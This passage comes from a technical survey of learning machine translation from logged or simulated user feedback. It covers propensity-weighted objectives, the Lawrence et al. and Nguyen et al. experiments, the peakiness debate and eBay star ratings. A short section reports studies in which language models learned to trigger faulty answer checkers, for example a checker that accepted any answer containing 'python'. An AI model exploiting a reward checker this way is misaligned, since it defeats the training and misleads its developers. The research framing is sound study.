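When the propensity is 1, the IPS weight of a record is simply the new system's probability of the logged translation. Lawrence and colleagues call the resulting objective deterministic propensity matching (DPM):

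$$\hat V_{\text{DPM}}(\pi_w) = \frac{\pi_w(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_1\mid\mathbf{x}_1)\,\delta_1 + \dots + \pi_w(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_n\mid\mathbf{x}_n)\,\delta_n}{n}$$

Suppose the log has two records. The old system translated "Das Schloss ist alt" as "The castle is old", which earned a reward of 0.9. It translated "Das Schloss klemmt" as "The castle is stuck", which earned 0.1 because the sentence is about a lock. The table gives the value of the objective for three possible new systems, with a reweighted version in the last column.

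| Probability of "The castle is old" | Probability of "The castle is stuck" | Plain objective | Reweighted objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.90 |

The plain objective is highest when both logged translations have probability 1, which reproduces the old system's output, including its mistake. Even a reward of 0.1 adds to the sum, while the correct translation, "The lock is stuck", adds nothing because it is not in the log. In their companion paper, Lawrence and colleagues proved that the same happens with any log whose rewards are all positive. This is a case of the propensity overfitting that Swaminathan and Joachims had found in logs with exploration.

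The reweighted objective applies self-normalisation, dividing by the sum of the probabilities:

$$\hat V_{\text{DPM+R}}(\pi_w) = \frac{\sum_{t}\delta_t\,\pi_w(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_t\mid\mathbf{x}_t)}{\sum_{t}\pi_w(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_t\mid\mathbf{x}_t)}$$

When the logging system explores, this division is justified because the weights should average 1. That justification does not apply to a deterministic log, but the division is still useful because raising the probability of one logged translation reduces the others' share of the total weight. With the division, raising the probability of "The castle is stuck" from 0 to 1 lowers the objective from 0.90 to 0.50.

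The gradient makes the competition explicit. Writing $\pi_t$ for the new system's probability of the $t$-th logged translation and $\hat V$ for the current value of the reweighted objective, one can rearrange it as

$$\nabla \hat V = \sum_{t}\frac{\pi_t}{\sum_u \pi_u}\,\big(\delta_t-\hat V\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_t$$

Each reward therefore counts only relative to $\hat V$, which acts as a baseline. If both translations start with the same probability, $\hat V$ is 0.5, so training raises the probability of "The castle is old" and lowers that of "The castle is stuck". Jeunen and Gupta mention the related result that optimising a self-normalised objective is equivalent to optimising plain IPS with a particular baseline.

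But this baseline rises as training succeeds. Suppose a third record has a reward of 0.8. If all three translations start with equal probability, $\hat V$ is 0.6 and training initially favours the third translation. Once $\hat V$ passes 0.8, training pushes its probability down. The objective reaches its maximum of 0.9 when "The castle is old" is the only logged translation with any probability left, even if that probability is only 1%, as the last row of the table shows. The companion paper contains a general proof that the reweighted objective is at its maximum when every logged translation below the top reward has probability zero, however good it was.

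Developers can stop training before it gets that far by regularly checking the system on separate validation sentences. However, early stopping does not control where the probability taken from a logged translation goes. When "The castle is stuck" becomes less likely, some other translation of "Das Schloss klemmt" has to become more likely. It may be "The lock is stuck", or something even worse than the logged translation, in which case the new system could end up worse than the old one. A fixed baseline of 0.5 would keep training from penalizing the translation with the reward of 0.8, but it would not help choose a replacement for "The castle is stuck".

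### Filling the gap with predicted rewards

To choose a replacement, the system needs some estimate of the rewards of translations outside the log. Lawrence and colleagues obtained it from a reward estimator $\hat\delta$ and added its predictions to the reweighted objective, in the manner of doubly robust estimation. They call the result the doubly controlled objective:

$$\hat V_{\hat c\text{DC}}(\pi_w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\big(\delta_t-\hat c\,\hat\delta_t\big)\,\bar\pi_t + \hat c\sum_{\mathbf{y}}\hat\delta(\mathbf{x}_t,\mathbf{y})\,\pi_w(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x}_t)\Big], \qquad \bar\pi_t = \frac{\pi_t}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_u\pi_u}$$

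where $\hat\delta_t$ is the predicted reward of the logged translation and $\hat c$ is a number that sets how much the predictions count.

Suppose that $\hat c = 1$ and that the estimator is right about both logged translations and predicts 0.7 for "The lock is stuck". The differences $\delta_t-\hat\delta_t$ are then zero, and only the inner sum matters. A system that reproduces both logged translations scores (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. Replacing the translation whose reward is 0.1 with "The lock is stuck" raises the score to (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.8, while replacing it with a translation whose predicted reward is 0.05 lowers the score to 0.475. The objective therefore favours moving probability to "The lock is stuck".

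The first part of the formula corrects the estimator's errors on logged translations, but the log has no record that could correct its prediction for "The lock is stuck". The objective therefore has the form of the doubly robust estimator but lacks its main guarantee.

The best value of $\hat c$ follows from a short calculation. The aim is to make the corrected rewards $\delta-\hat c\,\hat\delta$ vary as little as possible, and their variance is

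$$\text{Var}(\delta) + \hat c^{\,2}\,\text{Var}(\hat\delta) - 2\hat c\,\text{Cov}(\delta,\hat\delta)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat c$ to zero gives

$$\hat c = \frac{\text{Cov}(\delta,\hat\delta)}{\text{Var}(\hat\delta)}$$

$\hat c$ is the slope of the line that best predicts the actual rewards from the estimated ones. If the estimator's predictions are unrelated to the rewards, $\hat c$ is 0 and only the reweighted objective remains. A value above 1 means the estimator understates the differences between good and bad translations, and the formula then scales up its predictions.

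### Adapting a parliamentary translator to talks and news

Lawrence and colleagues tested these objectives on a common practical problem, translating a kind of text the system was not built for. They trained a German-English system on European Parliament debates, web pages and news commentary, then had it translate 122,000 sentences from TED talk transcripts. A French-English system trained on parliamentary debates translated 30,000 sentences of news commentary. For the news task, they also assumed the operator had English news text to train a second language model, which accounts for the two extra weights.

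Each log contained the system's top translation of every sentence. The reward was the sentence-level BLEU score against a hidden reference, so no people rated the translations. For comparison, the researchers also tuned a system on the references. That system's score is roughly the best that these training sentences allow.

The reward estimator was a random forest that averaged the predictions of ten decision trees. It predicted a translation's BLEU score from the same features the translation system used. In cross-validation, its average prediction was within 0.67 BLEU of the true average for the talks and 0.23 for the news. But its predictions for individual sentences were poor, with a typical error of 15 BLEU for the talks and 11 for the news.

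The estimator's task was also difficult because it learned only from translations that the old system had ranked first, and then had to score up to 1,000 candidates per sentence. Strehl and colleagues had warned against relying on a model like this. If one option appears a million times in a log and another a hundred times, a model that can't fit both well will fit the common option at the expense of the rare one, yet a search for the highest prediction may well pick the rare one. This risk was smaller in the translation experiment than in an advertising system with hundreds of thousands of choices, because all the candidates came from a working translation system and the estimator's errors could partly cancel when thousands of sentences together determined a dozen weights.

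Training started from the old system's weights. The denominator of $\bar\pi_t$ is reliable only if it covers many records, so the researchers processed 10,000 or 30,000 sentences at a time. They chose the batch size, learning rate and stopping point by BLEU on validation sets of 3,000 sentences for the talks and 1,000 for the news, so the method still needed some reference translations. Stopping at the right moment probably matters, given the proofs about degenerate solutions.

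### Results with and without exploration

On the TED test set, the old system scored 22.76 BLEU and the system tuned on references scored 25.58. On the news test set, they scored 25.27 and 28.08. The next table shows how much each objective improved on the old system. It also includes a second set of experiments, in which the old system explored by sampling each logged translation from its own probability distribution. For these logs, the objectives used ordinary propensity weights instead of the plain probabilities.

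| Objective | TED, top translation logged | TED, random draw logged | News, top translation logged | News, random draw logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting only | +0.67 | +0.58 | +0.94 | +0.81 |
| With reward estimator, $\hat c = 1$ | +1.41 | +2.04 | +1.05 | +1.18 |
| With reward estimator, best $\hat c$ | +2.02 | +2.09 | +1.13 | +0.95 |

All the gains from deterministic logs were statistically significant. On the talks, the best objective closed 72% of the gap to the system tuned on references, without using correct translations of the training sentences. Reweighting alone closed 24%, so most of the improvement came from the estimator.

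On the news, the best objective closed only 40% of the gap, and the estimator added little. Lawrence and colleagues attribute part of this to $\hat c$. On the talks, it averaged 1.35, and adjusting it gained a further 0.61 BLEU, a significant improvement. On the news, it never exceeded 1.14, so adjusting it hardly changed the objective. The news log was also only a quarter the size of the talks log. They did not report a result for the plain objective, so only the proof supports the claim that it tends to copy the old system.

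Exploration made little difference. In five of the six comparisons between deterministic and random logs, the gains differed by at most 0.2 BLEU, which was not significant. The exception was the estimator with $\hat c = 1$ on the talks, which gained 0.63 BLEU more with exploration. Adjusting $\hat c$ made up for this difference, and Lawrence and colleagues concluded that deterministic logging is acceptable.

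These results make it unlikely that deterministic logging is much worse, at least in this setting, but they do not prove that the two kinds of log are equally good. A test that finds no significant difference may have been too weak to detect one. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a typical translation experiment with a test set of 2,000 sentences, the size of the news test set here, finds a true difference of 1 BLEU significant only about 75% of the time.

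That estimate comes from neural systems that probably differed more from one another than these did. Lawrence and colleagues' test could detect differences of about 0.6 BLEU on the 3,000 TED test sentences, but it could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 or 0.3. To show equivalence, researchers would have to set in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then show that the data rule out anything larger. The test randomly swaps the two systems' translations of the same sentences, so it accounts for chance in the choice of test sentences but not for variation between training runs.

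### The estimates were too inaccurate to choose a system

Lawrence and colleagues also tried to estimate a new system's BLEU from the log. They allowed exploration for this purpose, on the assumption that an operator could divert a small part of its traffic. They created five logs of 10,000 sentences with randomly drawn translations, and used them to evaluate the system tuned on references. The next table gives the average error, with the standard deviation across the five logs in brackets:

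| Estimator | TED | News |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised IPS | +4.00 (0.64) | −7.78 (0.97) |
| Doubly robust, $\hat c = 1$ | +7.98 (3.83) | +6.63 (4.13) |
| Doubly robust, best $\hat c$ | +6.07 (2.06) | +0.95 (2.33) |

The new system was about 2.8 BLEU better than the old one on the test sets, and five of the six average errors are larger than that. An operator relying on self-normalised IPS for the news data would have concluded that the new system was roughly 5 BLEU worse. The estimate was almost equally wrong in all five logs, so chance does not explain the error. The remaining estimator was off by less than 1 BLEU on average, but its results varied so much between logs that a single estimate could not reliably show which system was better.

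The researchers attribute the doubly robust estimator's overestimates to the random forest, which tends to predict rewards that are too high. They still conclude that standard off-policy evaluation applies to statistical machine translation when the log contains exploration. This conclusion is hard to accept if the purpose is to decide whether to release a system.

Training was much less sensitive to these errors. On the talks, the doubly robust estimator with the best $\hat c$ was less accurate than self-normalised IPS, but training with it gained 2.09 BLEU, compared with 0.58 for self-normalised IPS. An objective can overstate every system's quality and still rank better weights above worse ones. This fits the later finding from recommendation data that accurate estimates matter less for training than an objective that is easy to optimise.

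### Do varied sentences replace exploration?

Lawrence and colleagues attribute their success to implicit exploration. A deterministic system always gives a sentence the same translation, but it may translate the same word differently in different sentences. For example, it may translate "Schloss" as "castle" in most places and as "lock" next to the word for "bicycle". The log then contains feedback on both translations, even though the system never chose at random.

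The idea comes from online advertising. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li compared methods of choosing advertisements. Always showing the advertisement with the highest predicted click rate lost 5.00% compared with the best possible choices, while the best method with deliberate exploration lost 3.72% and random choice lost 31.95%. They offered the changing mix of users and pages as "a possible explanation" for why the first method did so well without exploring.

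Unlike a system that learns from a stored log, the program in their experiment updated itself every hour. If an advertisement got fewer clicks than predicted, its predicted click rate fell and the program tried another one. A translation service that stays fixed while its log grows will repeat its mistakes throughout the log. The experiment also simulated clicks with the same type of formula that the program used to predict them, so what the program learned from one page was likely to carry over to others.

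Varied inputs alone do not make up for a lack of exploration. The customers varied in the "Sie" and "du" example, which follows Langford and colleagues' proof, but we cannot tell from the log whether "du" earned better ratings because everyone prefers it or because private customers rate more generously.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, worked out a condition under which varied inputs do suffice. They studied a program that chooses between two actions, always takes the one that looks better and updates its estimates as it goes along. The reward of each action is a linear function of the input's features $X$, plus noise. The condition, which they call covariate diversity, is that for some $\lambda_0 > 0$ and every direction $u$,

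$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^{\top}\,\mathbb{1}\{X^{\top}u\ge 0\}\big]\Big)\ \ge\ \lambda_0$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix. The program's current estimates divide the possible inputs into two groups, one for each action. The condition requires the inputs in each group to vary in every respect that could affect the reward. If they do, the program can learn how each feature influences each action's reward, and its losses grow no faster than those of the best methods with exploration. Without the condition, or with more than two actions, it sometimes finds the best policy but may settle permanently on a worse one.

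The "Sie" and "du" log violates this condition because everyone who got "Sie" was a business, so the log has no data on how private customers would react to it. If each form had gone to a mixture of customers, an ordinary regression could have separated the effect of the form from that of the customer. The regression would have relied on the assumption that rewards are linear, which could not be confirmed from the log for combinations that never occurred.

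Lawrence and colleagues cite Bastani's work as a formal account of implicit exploration, but its proof does not cover their experiments, because a sentence has far more than two possible translations and the logging system did not learn while it collected the logs. Lawrence and colleagues also did not test their explanation directly, for instance by comparing logs of the same size with more and less varied sentences.

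The experiment's design suggests a somewhat different explanation from theirs. They describe the exploration in terms of words and phrases, but neither the translation system nor the reward estimator could store a preference for "lock" in a particular context, because both relied on a dozen general features. The log only had to show which mixture of features tends to earn a high reward, for example whether fluent but loose translations do better than literal but clumsy ones. Tens of thousands of varied sentences probably contain enough examples of both. If so, deterministic logging worked because there was so little to learn, and the result may not carry over to a neural network with millions of weights.

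The reweighting was also hard to apply to neural networks, because computing the probabilities of all logged translations together takes too much memory. The companion paper left this problem open, and a later method avoided it by reusing sums from an earlier training step. Riezler, writing for Heidelberg University in 2019, took a more cautious view of implicit exploration than the one in the 2017 paper. He described relying on it as a matter of hope, because a learning algorithm cannot increase the variation already in the data.

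These findings are consistent with the impossibility results, which establish that some logs cannot be used to determine a new system's value. A system trained on such a log may still be better. Lawrence and colleagues could tell that theirs was better because they had references for the test sentences. An operator with only the log would have had to rely on the inaccurate estimates described above.

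### Feedback without human noise

The simulated feedback was also much better than real user feedback. Every sentence in the log had a fine-grained score, and the same translation of the same sentence would always have received the same score. BLEU was also the evaluation metric. If BLEU gives higher scores to translations of a certain length or style, a system that learned from the rewards to produce such translations would score higher on the test set, whether or not readers liked them.

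Customers rate few translations, use only a handful of grades and may disagree with one another or with themselves. The experiments therefore study missing exploration separately from unreliable ratings. Researchers at eBay later faced both problems when they trained on customers' star ratings with objectives of this kind, and the ratings did not improve their system.

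## Simulated raters: how much noise a translation system can learn through

To test how much inconsistency in ratings a translation system can tolerate, researchers at the University of Maryland deliberately distorted clean scores in a 2017 study. Their neural system learned online, from ratings of translations it generated itself, so they could study the effect of distorted ratings without the gaps that an older system leaves in a log.

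### Learning from one sampled translation

Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, show why a system can learn online from a single randomly drawn translation per round. The aim is to maximise the expected reward, which for a given input is

$$V(\theta) = \sum_{\mathbf{y}} \pi_\theta(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})\,\delta(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})$$

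Computing the gradient of this sum seems to require a rating for every possible translation. But $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so the gradient can also be written as

$$\nabla V(\theta) = \sum_{\mathbf{y}} \pi_\theta(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})\;\delta(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})$$

This gradient is the average of $\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over translations drawn from the system's own probabilities. The online update needs only one draw and its rating because the resulting gradient estimate is unbiased. According to the theory that Sokolov and colleagues apply, the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to the variance of these estimates. Noisy ratings increase the variance, so the system needs more rounds.

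A common way to reduce the variance is to subtract the average reward so far from each new reward. The expected update stays the same because the probabilities always sum to 1, so $\sum_{\mathbf{y}}\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta = \nabla\sum_{\mathbf{y}}\pi_\theta = 0$. Individual updates now make translations that score below the average less probable, as with the baseline in the reweighted objective.

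In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) applied the method to a neural network. They trained a French-English system on parliamentary debates, then adapted it to news commentary and TED talks, using a measure similar to BLEU to simulate user ratings. On news commentary, the system improved from 27.20 to 31.28 BLEU, about two thirds of the way to the 33.31 it reached with reference translations. On the talks, it gained 5.89 BLEU. Subtracting the average reward accounted for roughly 1 BLEU of these gains.

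The feedback was plentiful as well as high in quality. The best news system used about 755,000 ratings for 40,000 sentences, so the simulated user scored about 19 translations of each sentence, which few real readers would do.

### The 2017 shared task

Amazon and Heidelberg University's competition allowed only one translation per sentence. Sokolov and colleagues ranked the systems by the sum of their scores over the whole training phase, so poor translations made while exploring counted too. The table shows these sums divided by the number of sentences, on a scale from 0 to 100.

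| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| German source text, copied unchanged | 5.0 |
| Winner of the 2016 news translation contest, no learning | 10.8 |
| Statistical system, no learning | 17.7 |
| Statistical system, best of three online learners | 17.4 |
| Neural system, no learning | 17.1 |
| Neural system, learning online | 18.3 |
| Neural system, learning online, average reward subtracted | 16.4 |
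| Maryland's neural system with selected training data, no learning | 19.1 |
| Neural system trained on the hidden references | 60.1 |

Online learning improved the neural system by 1.2 points, but the statistical learners did slightly worse than the same kind of system without learning. Subtracting the average reward, which had helped in the French-English experiments, lowered the score here. The 60.1 in the last row overstates what was achievable, since that system translated sentences it had been trained on.

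The best entry, described by Sharaf, Feng and colleagues (2017) in *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task*, used German product descriptions collected from the server to select its training data, and did not learn from the scores. Language models found the sentences in the permitted data that were most similar to those descriptions. Training on the best-matching 30% raised the average score by about 1.5 points, so knowing what customers wanted translated helped at least as much as 1.3 million scores.

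The Maryland team also tried adding reinforcement learning to this. In the development phase, the system at first lost about 3 BLEU because it had to draw translations at random instead of choosing the most probable words. It made up the loss after about 40,000 scored sentences. In the final phase, a bug submitted some translations in the wrong order, so there is no complete result.

### A critic that predicts the score

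In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) criticised earlier studies for giving the system exactly the score it was supposed to maximise. Real ratings come on coarse scales, vary from person to person and may be systematically too harsh or too generous.

Their system has two parts. The actor is the translation model, and the critic is a second network that predicts the final score from the source sentence and the words written so far. The actor's update is

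$$\sum_{t=1}^{m}\big(\delta - \hat V(\mathbf{x}, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\mathbf{x}, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where $\hat V$ is the critic's prediction before the $t$-th word and $m$ is the length of the translation. The critic learns at the same time by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the actual score.

Suppose the system translates "Das Schloss klemmt" as "The castle is stuck" and receives a score of 0.3. If the critic predicted 0.5 before "castle" and 0.2 after it, the update gives "castle" a weight of −0.2 and makes it less probable. The word "is" gets a weight of +0.1 because the score was higher than the critic predicted after "castle". A single score for the sentence can therefore affect its words differently, provided the critic's predictions are good.

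The researchers first tried a critic that scored every possible next word, but it did not produce reasonable results. They explain that such a critic tends to overestimate words the system rarely tries. Strehl and colleagues ran into the same problem when they searched for the advertisement with the highest predicted click rate.

### Three distortions

The simulated expert's rating was a sentence-level BLEU score $s$ between 0 and 1. The system saw only a distorted version $s'$ during the learning phase. On a coarse scale with $g+1$ steps,

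$$s' = \frac{\text{round}(g\,s)}{g}$$

To imitate the variation between raters, Nguyen and colleagues used 7,200 translations that several crowd workers each had scored from 0 to 100. They took the average rating of a translation as its true value, measured how far individual ratings strayed from it, and fitted two straight lines to the result. With $s$ on the 0 to 100 scale, the simulated rating is

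$$s' \sim \mathcal N\big(s,\ \lambda\,\sigma(s)^2\big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \begin{cases}0.64\,s - 0.02 & \text{if } s < 50\\ 67 - 0.67\,s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Raters agree most about very good and very bad translations and least about mediocre ones. Setting $\lambda = 1$ reproduces the variance of the crowd workers. Harsh and generous raters follow the formula

$$s' = s^{\rho}$$

with $\rho$ above 1 for harsh raters and below 1 for generous ones.

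The German-English system's translations scored 0.38 on average before it received any ratings. The table shows what each distortion does to a translation with this score and to a better one:

| Distortion | True score 0.38 | True score 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-step scale ($g=5$) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Two-valued rating ($g=1$) | 0 | 1 |
| Human-level variance ($\lambda=1$) | 0.38, standard deviation 0.24 | 0.60, standard deviation 0.27 |
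| Very harsh ($\rho=4$) | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Very generous ($\rho=0.25$) | 0.79 | 0.88 |

Harsh and generous raters still put the two translations in the right order. With human-level variance, the worse translation gets the higher rating about 27% of the time.

### How much of the gain survived

Nguyen and colleagues trained German-English and Chinese-English systems on TED talks with references, then let them learn from ratings of about 165,000 further translations, one per sentence. With undistorted scores, sentence-level BLEU rose by 2.82 points for German and 1.08 for Chinese. The distortions had the following effects on these gains:

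- **Coarse scales:** A scale with six or more steps cost nothing. Even two-valued ratings gave an improvement of at least a point.
- **Variance:** The systems tolerated about 20% of the crowd workers' variance without loss. At the full human level, the gains fell by about 30%, to roughly 2.0 points for German and 0.8 for Chinese. Higher variance reduced them quickly, but the systems still improved.
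- **Harsh and generous raters:** Most settings cost less than 10% of the gain. The harshest raters cost up to 35%.

The paper calls the method robust and says in its introduction that results "do not significantly degrade" under realistic noise. That is hard to reconcile with the 30% loss. For German, the loss is about 0.8 points, while the confidence interval around the undistorted gain is only ±0.03. In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues cite the same experiments to illustrate "how badly" translation systems handle human-level noise. This is too negative, because systems trained on ratings with that much noise kept most of their gains. The results support a claim in between, that such noise makes learning less efficient but does not prevent it.

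The simulated rating errors were independent and averaged zero. With an error $\varepsilon$, the system receives $\delta + \varepsilon$ instead of $\delta$, and the extra term $\varepsilon\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ in the update also averages zero. The noise increases the variance of the updates but doesn't change their average direction, so more ratings can compensate for it. Errors that many users share, such as rating the product instead of the translation, would not cancel. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that real noise probably depends on the input. A later study of 800 TED translations measured how much people disagree.

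The critic also learned to predict scores from undistorted BLEU before the noisy phase began, so it could already estimate a normal score well. An operator might not be able to give a critic this advantage.

More than 95% of the sentences in the learning phase had already appeared in the earlier training with references, so the gains of 2.82 and 1.08 mainly reflect better translations of familiar sentences. On unseen test sentences, learning from undistorted ratings raised ordinary BLEU by 1.82 for German and 0.86 for Chinese. One more round of training with references instead of ratings raised it by 1.48 and 1.18.

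Sentence-level BLEU was also an average over randomly drawn translations. A system can raise this average by giving more probability to the words it already ranks first, because it then draws fewer unlikely words. The results for poorly trained systems suggest that this may have happened. A German system trained on its data only once gained 7.07 points on the sentence-level measure but 1.61 on the test set, where training with references gained 3.94. The two measures are not directly comparable, but on the test set the system always chose the most probable word, so giving that word more probability would not by itself have raised the score.

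### Random and systematic errors in language-model training

The distinction between random and shared errors also matters when language models are trained on mathematics and programming problems, where a program or another model checks the answers. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the model can learn to trigger may ruin it.

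Random errors in the rewards shrink the advantage of correct answers but don't necessarily remove it. If a checker wrongly accepts 20% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 20% of correct ones, incorrect answers earn 0.2 on average and correct ones 0.8, so the difference falls from 1 to 0.6. In one study, a model's accuracy rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, and to 75.9% with clean rewards. A systematic error did more damage in another study, where the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with clean rewards.

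Studies still disagree about how much noise is harmless. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found results close to the clean baseline at low to moderate noise, while *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level. The second study used the model's own wrong answers as false labels, so its errors were not random. The amount of noise a system can tolerate also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models tolerated up to 70% false labels in mathematics and science, but Llama models deteriorated at 50%.

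Recent work on translation often replaces human raters during training with a model that predicts their ratings. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) describes COMET-Kiwi, which was trained on professional translators' ratings and can score a translation without a reference translation. Such a model gives the same translation the same score every time, but its errors are systematic.

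### Does the gain come from the reward?

The noise experiments assume that a system improves because it learns from its ratings. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) challenged this assumption in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a German-English system with a reward based on BLEU, and its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every translation, the score rose to 30.72.

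A constant reward should have no effect on average, for the same reason that subtracting a constant is harmless, but individual updates can still add up to a change. Suppose a system gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another a probability of 0.1. Drawing the likely word raises that word's score by 0.1 units, and drawing the unlikely word lowers the likely word's score by 0.9 units. Over many draws, nine increases offset each decrease. However, most contexts come up only a few times in training, and nine times out of ten a single draw raises the score of the word that was already more likely.

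Choshen and colleagues call the result the peakiness effect, in which probability concentrates on the words that were already most likely, whatever the reward. They argue this may explain part of the improvement in BLEU. In simulations, they found that training rarely moved the correct word into first place unless it had started in second. When their translation system's first choice was wrong, the correct word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

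Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments in two settings. One German-English system practised on the TED talks it had already been trained on. The other had been trained on a different collection of texts and had to adapt to the talks. The table gives their BLEU scores on test talks:

| Training | Familiar texts | New texts |
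|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU as reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU as reward, average subtracted | 34.40 | 24.53 |

On new texts, informative rewards clearly helped, but constant rewards did not. Adjusting how randomly the system sampled translations brought the total gain to 4.5 BLEU, half the gain from training on references. A method that scores five translations of every sentence gained 6.7 BLEU, but users would be unlikely to provide that much feedback.

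The constant reward concentrated the system's probabilities more than any other method did, but it did not improve the translations. It also lowered the average probability of the words in the reference translations by 0.12, whereas BLEU rewards raised it by about 0.10. This is strong evidence that concentration alone does not explain the gains on new texts.

On familiar texts, none of the methods gained much more than 0.5 BLEU. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that there was little left to learn, which might explain why Choshen and colleagues saw no difference between real and constant rewards. This explanation doesn't fully resolve the disagreement, because a constant reward gained 0.4 BLEU in one study and almost nothing in the other. The studies also differ on the effect of subtracting the average reward, which prevented learning in the earlier study but improved it in the later one.

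The Maryland experiments fall into the doubtful case because nearly all their sentences were familiar. Their critic reduces the doubt somewhat, since it would soon learn to predict a constant reward and the updates would shrink towards zero. The gains were also lost under heavy noise, which suggests that the reward mattered, although noise can make training unstable for other reasons. A run with constant or random rewards would have been a more direct test, but Nguyen and colleagues did not report one.

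Readers may also not notice an improvement in BLEU. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, mentions a study in which gains from reinforcement learning did not appear in the human evaluation, and adds that such gains are hard to achieve over strong systems.

The same dispute has arisen over language models, some of which became better at mathematics when researchers assigned rewards at random. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test questions that had leaked into the training data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to a mechanism like the peakiness effect, in which random rewards mainly change how concentrated the model's probabilities are. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the effect depended on how far the original training had progressed. Early versions of a model hardly improved even with correct rewards, while some versions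 from the middle of training reached high accuracy with random ones. An operator who trains on user ratings can check for such effects by shuffling the ratings among the logged outputs and training a second system on them. If the second system improves as much as the first, the users' opinions did not contribute to the improvement.

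## eBay: star ratings failed and search queries worked

Researchers from eBay and Heidelberg University ran this shuffling check on real ratings in 2018. They trained a translation system on the stars that eBay customers gave to translated product titles, then repeated the training with the stars shuffled among the titles. Both versions scored 28.19 BLEU, slightly below the system's 28.38 before this training. The words that customers typed into the search box were more useful.

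### How customers gave stars

eBay's Spanish site showed customers machine translations of English listing titles. On a product page, moving the mouse over the title showed the original and a request to rate the translation out of five stars. Kreutzer and colleagues obtained about 148,000 such ratings for 69,412 titles. Two thirds of the titles had only one rating, and the researchers averaged the ratings for the rest. The resulting score was five stars for 40,064 titles, or 58%.

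eBay did not tell its customers what three or four stars should mean. The researchers also received only the averages, as Kreutzer (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, a doctoral thesis with a fuller account of the study, explains. They therefore could not correct for harsh raters or leave out inconsistent ones, as a later study of 800 TED translations did.

### An audit of the ratings

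Three bilingual annotators re-rated a balanced sample of 1,000 translations to check the customers' star ratings. Unlike the customers, they had written instructions. One star was for translations with errors that could mislead a buyer about the product, four stars required all the information in the original, and five stars also required fluent Spanish.

The annotators hardly agreed with one another. Kreutzer and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

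$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreeing pairs of ratings and $p_e$ is the share expected if everyone rated at random with the same overall frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators reached 0.12. If chance agreement were 30%, for example, they would have given the same number of stars in about 38% of cases. This measure is strict for a rating scale because four stars against five counts as the same disagreement as one against five.

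The rank correlation between the annotators' and the customers' average ratings was −0.05, so the customers' stars did not help to predict the annotators' ratings. The annotators may be part of the reason, since even perfect customer ratings would correlate only weakly with unreliable expert ratings.

Three other annotators had the easier task of marking whether they agreed with customers' ratings of 2,000 translations. They agreed moderately with one another (kappa 0.45), and the majority accepted 42.3% of the ratings. They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones.

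That pattern matters more than the 42.3%, which comes from a balanced sample. Annotators might well have accepted a larger share of the ratings in the full log, because most of those were high. But if translations are usually good whether they received one star or five, the stars do not help a system tell good translations from bad ones.

The annotators were not always right either. Customers gave one star to the translation of a listing for three kinds of bean seed, "Yellow Berggold, Purple King and Green Top Crop", while the annotators gave it 4.66. The Spanish title leaves "Bean Bush" in English and moves "King" to the end, so it describes a purple and green "Top Crop King". A buyer who wanted to know which varieties were included had reason to complain. In another published example, the translation of a phone charger's title omits "Universal 4in1 Dual USB". The annotators gave it 4.33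 stars, although their instructions allowed at most three if information was missing.

Kreutzer and colleagues list several reasons why star ratings may not measure translation quality. Customers may be reacting to the picture, the product or the whole purchase, and some may give false ratings on purpose. A customer who knows little English can judge whether the Spanish is fluent, but not whether it is correct. The originals also vary in quality, and most are strings of keywords rather than sentences, so it is often unclear what a good translation would look like.

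### Training on real and shuffled stars
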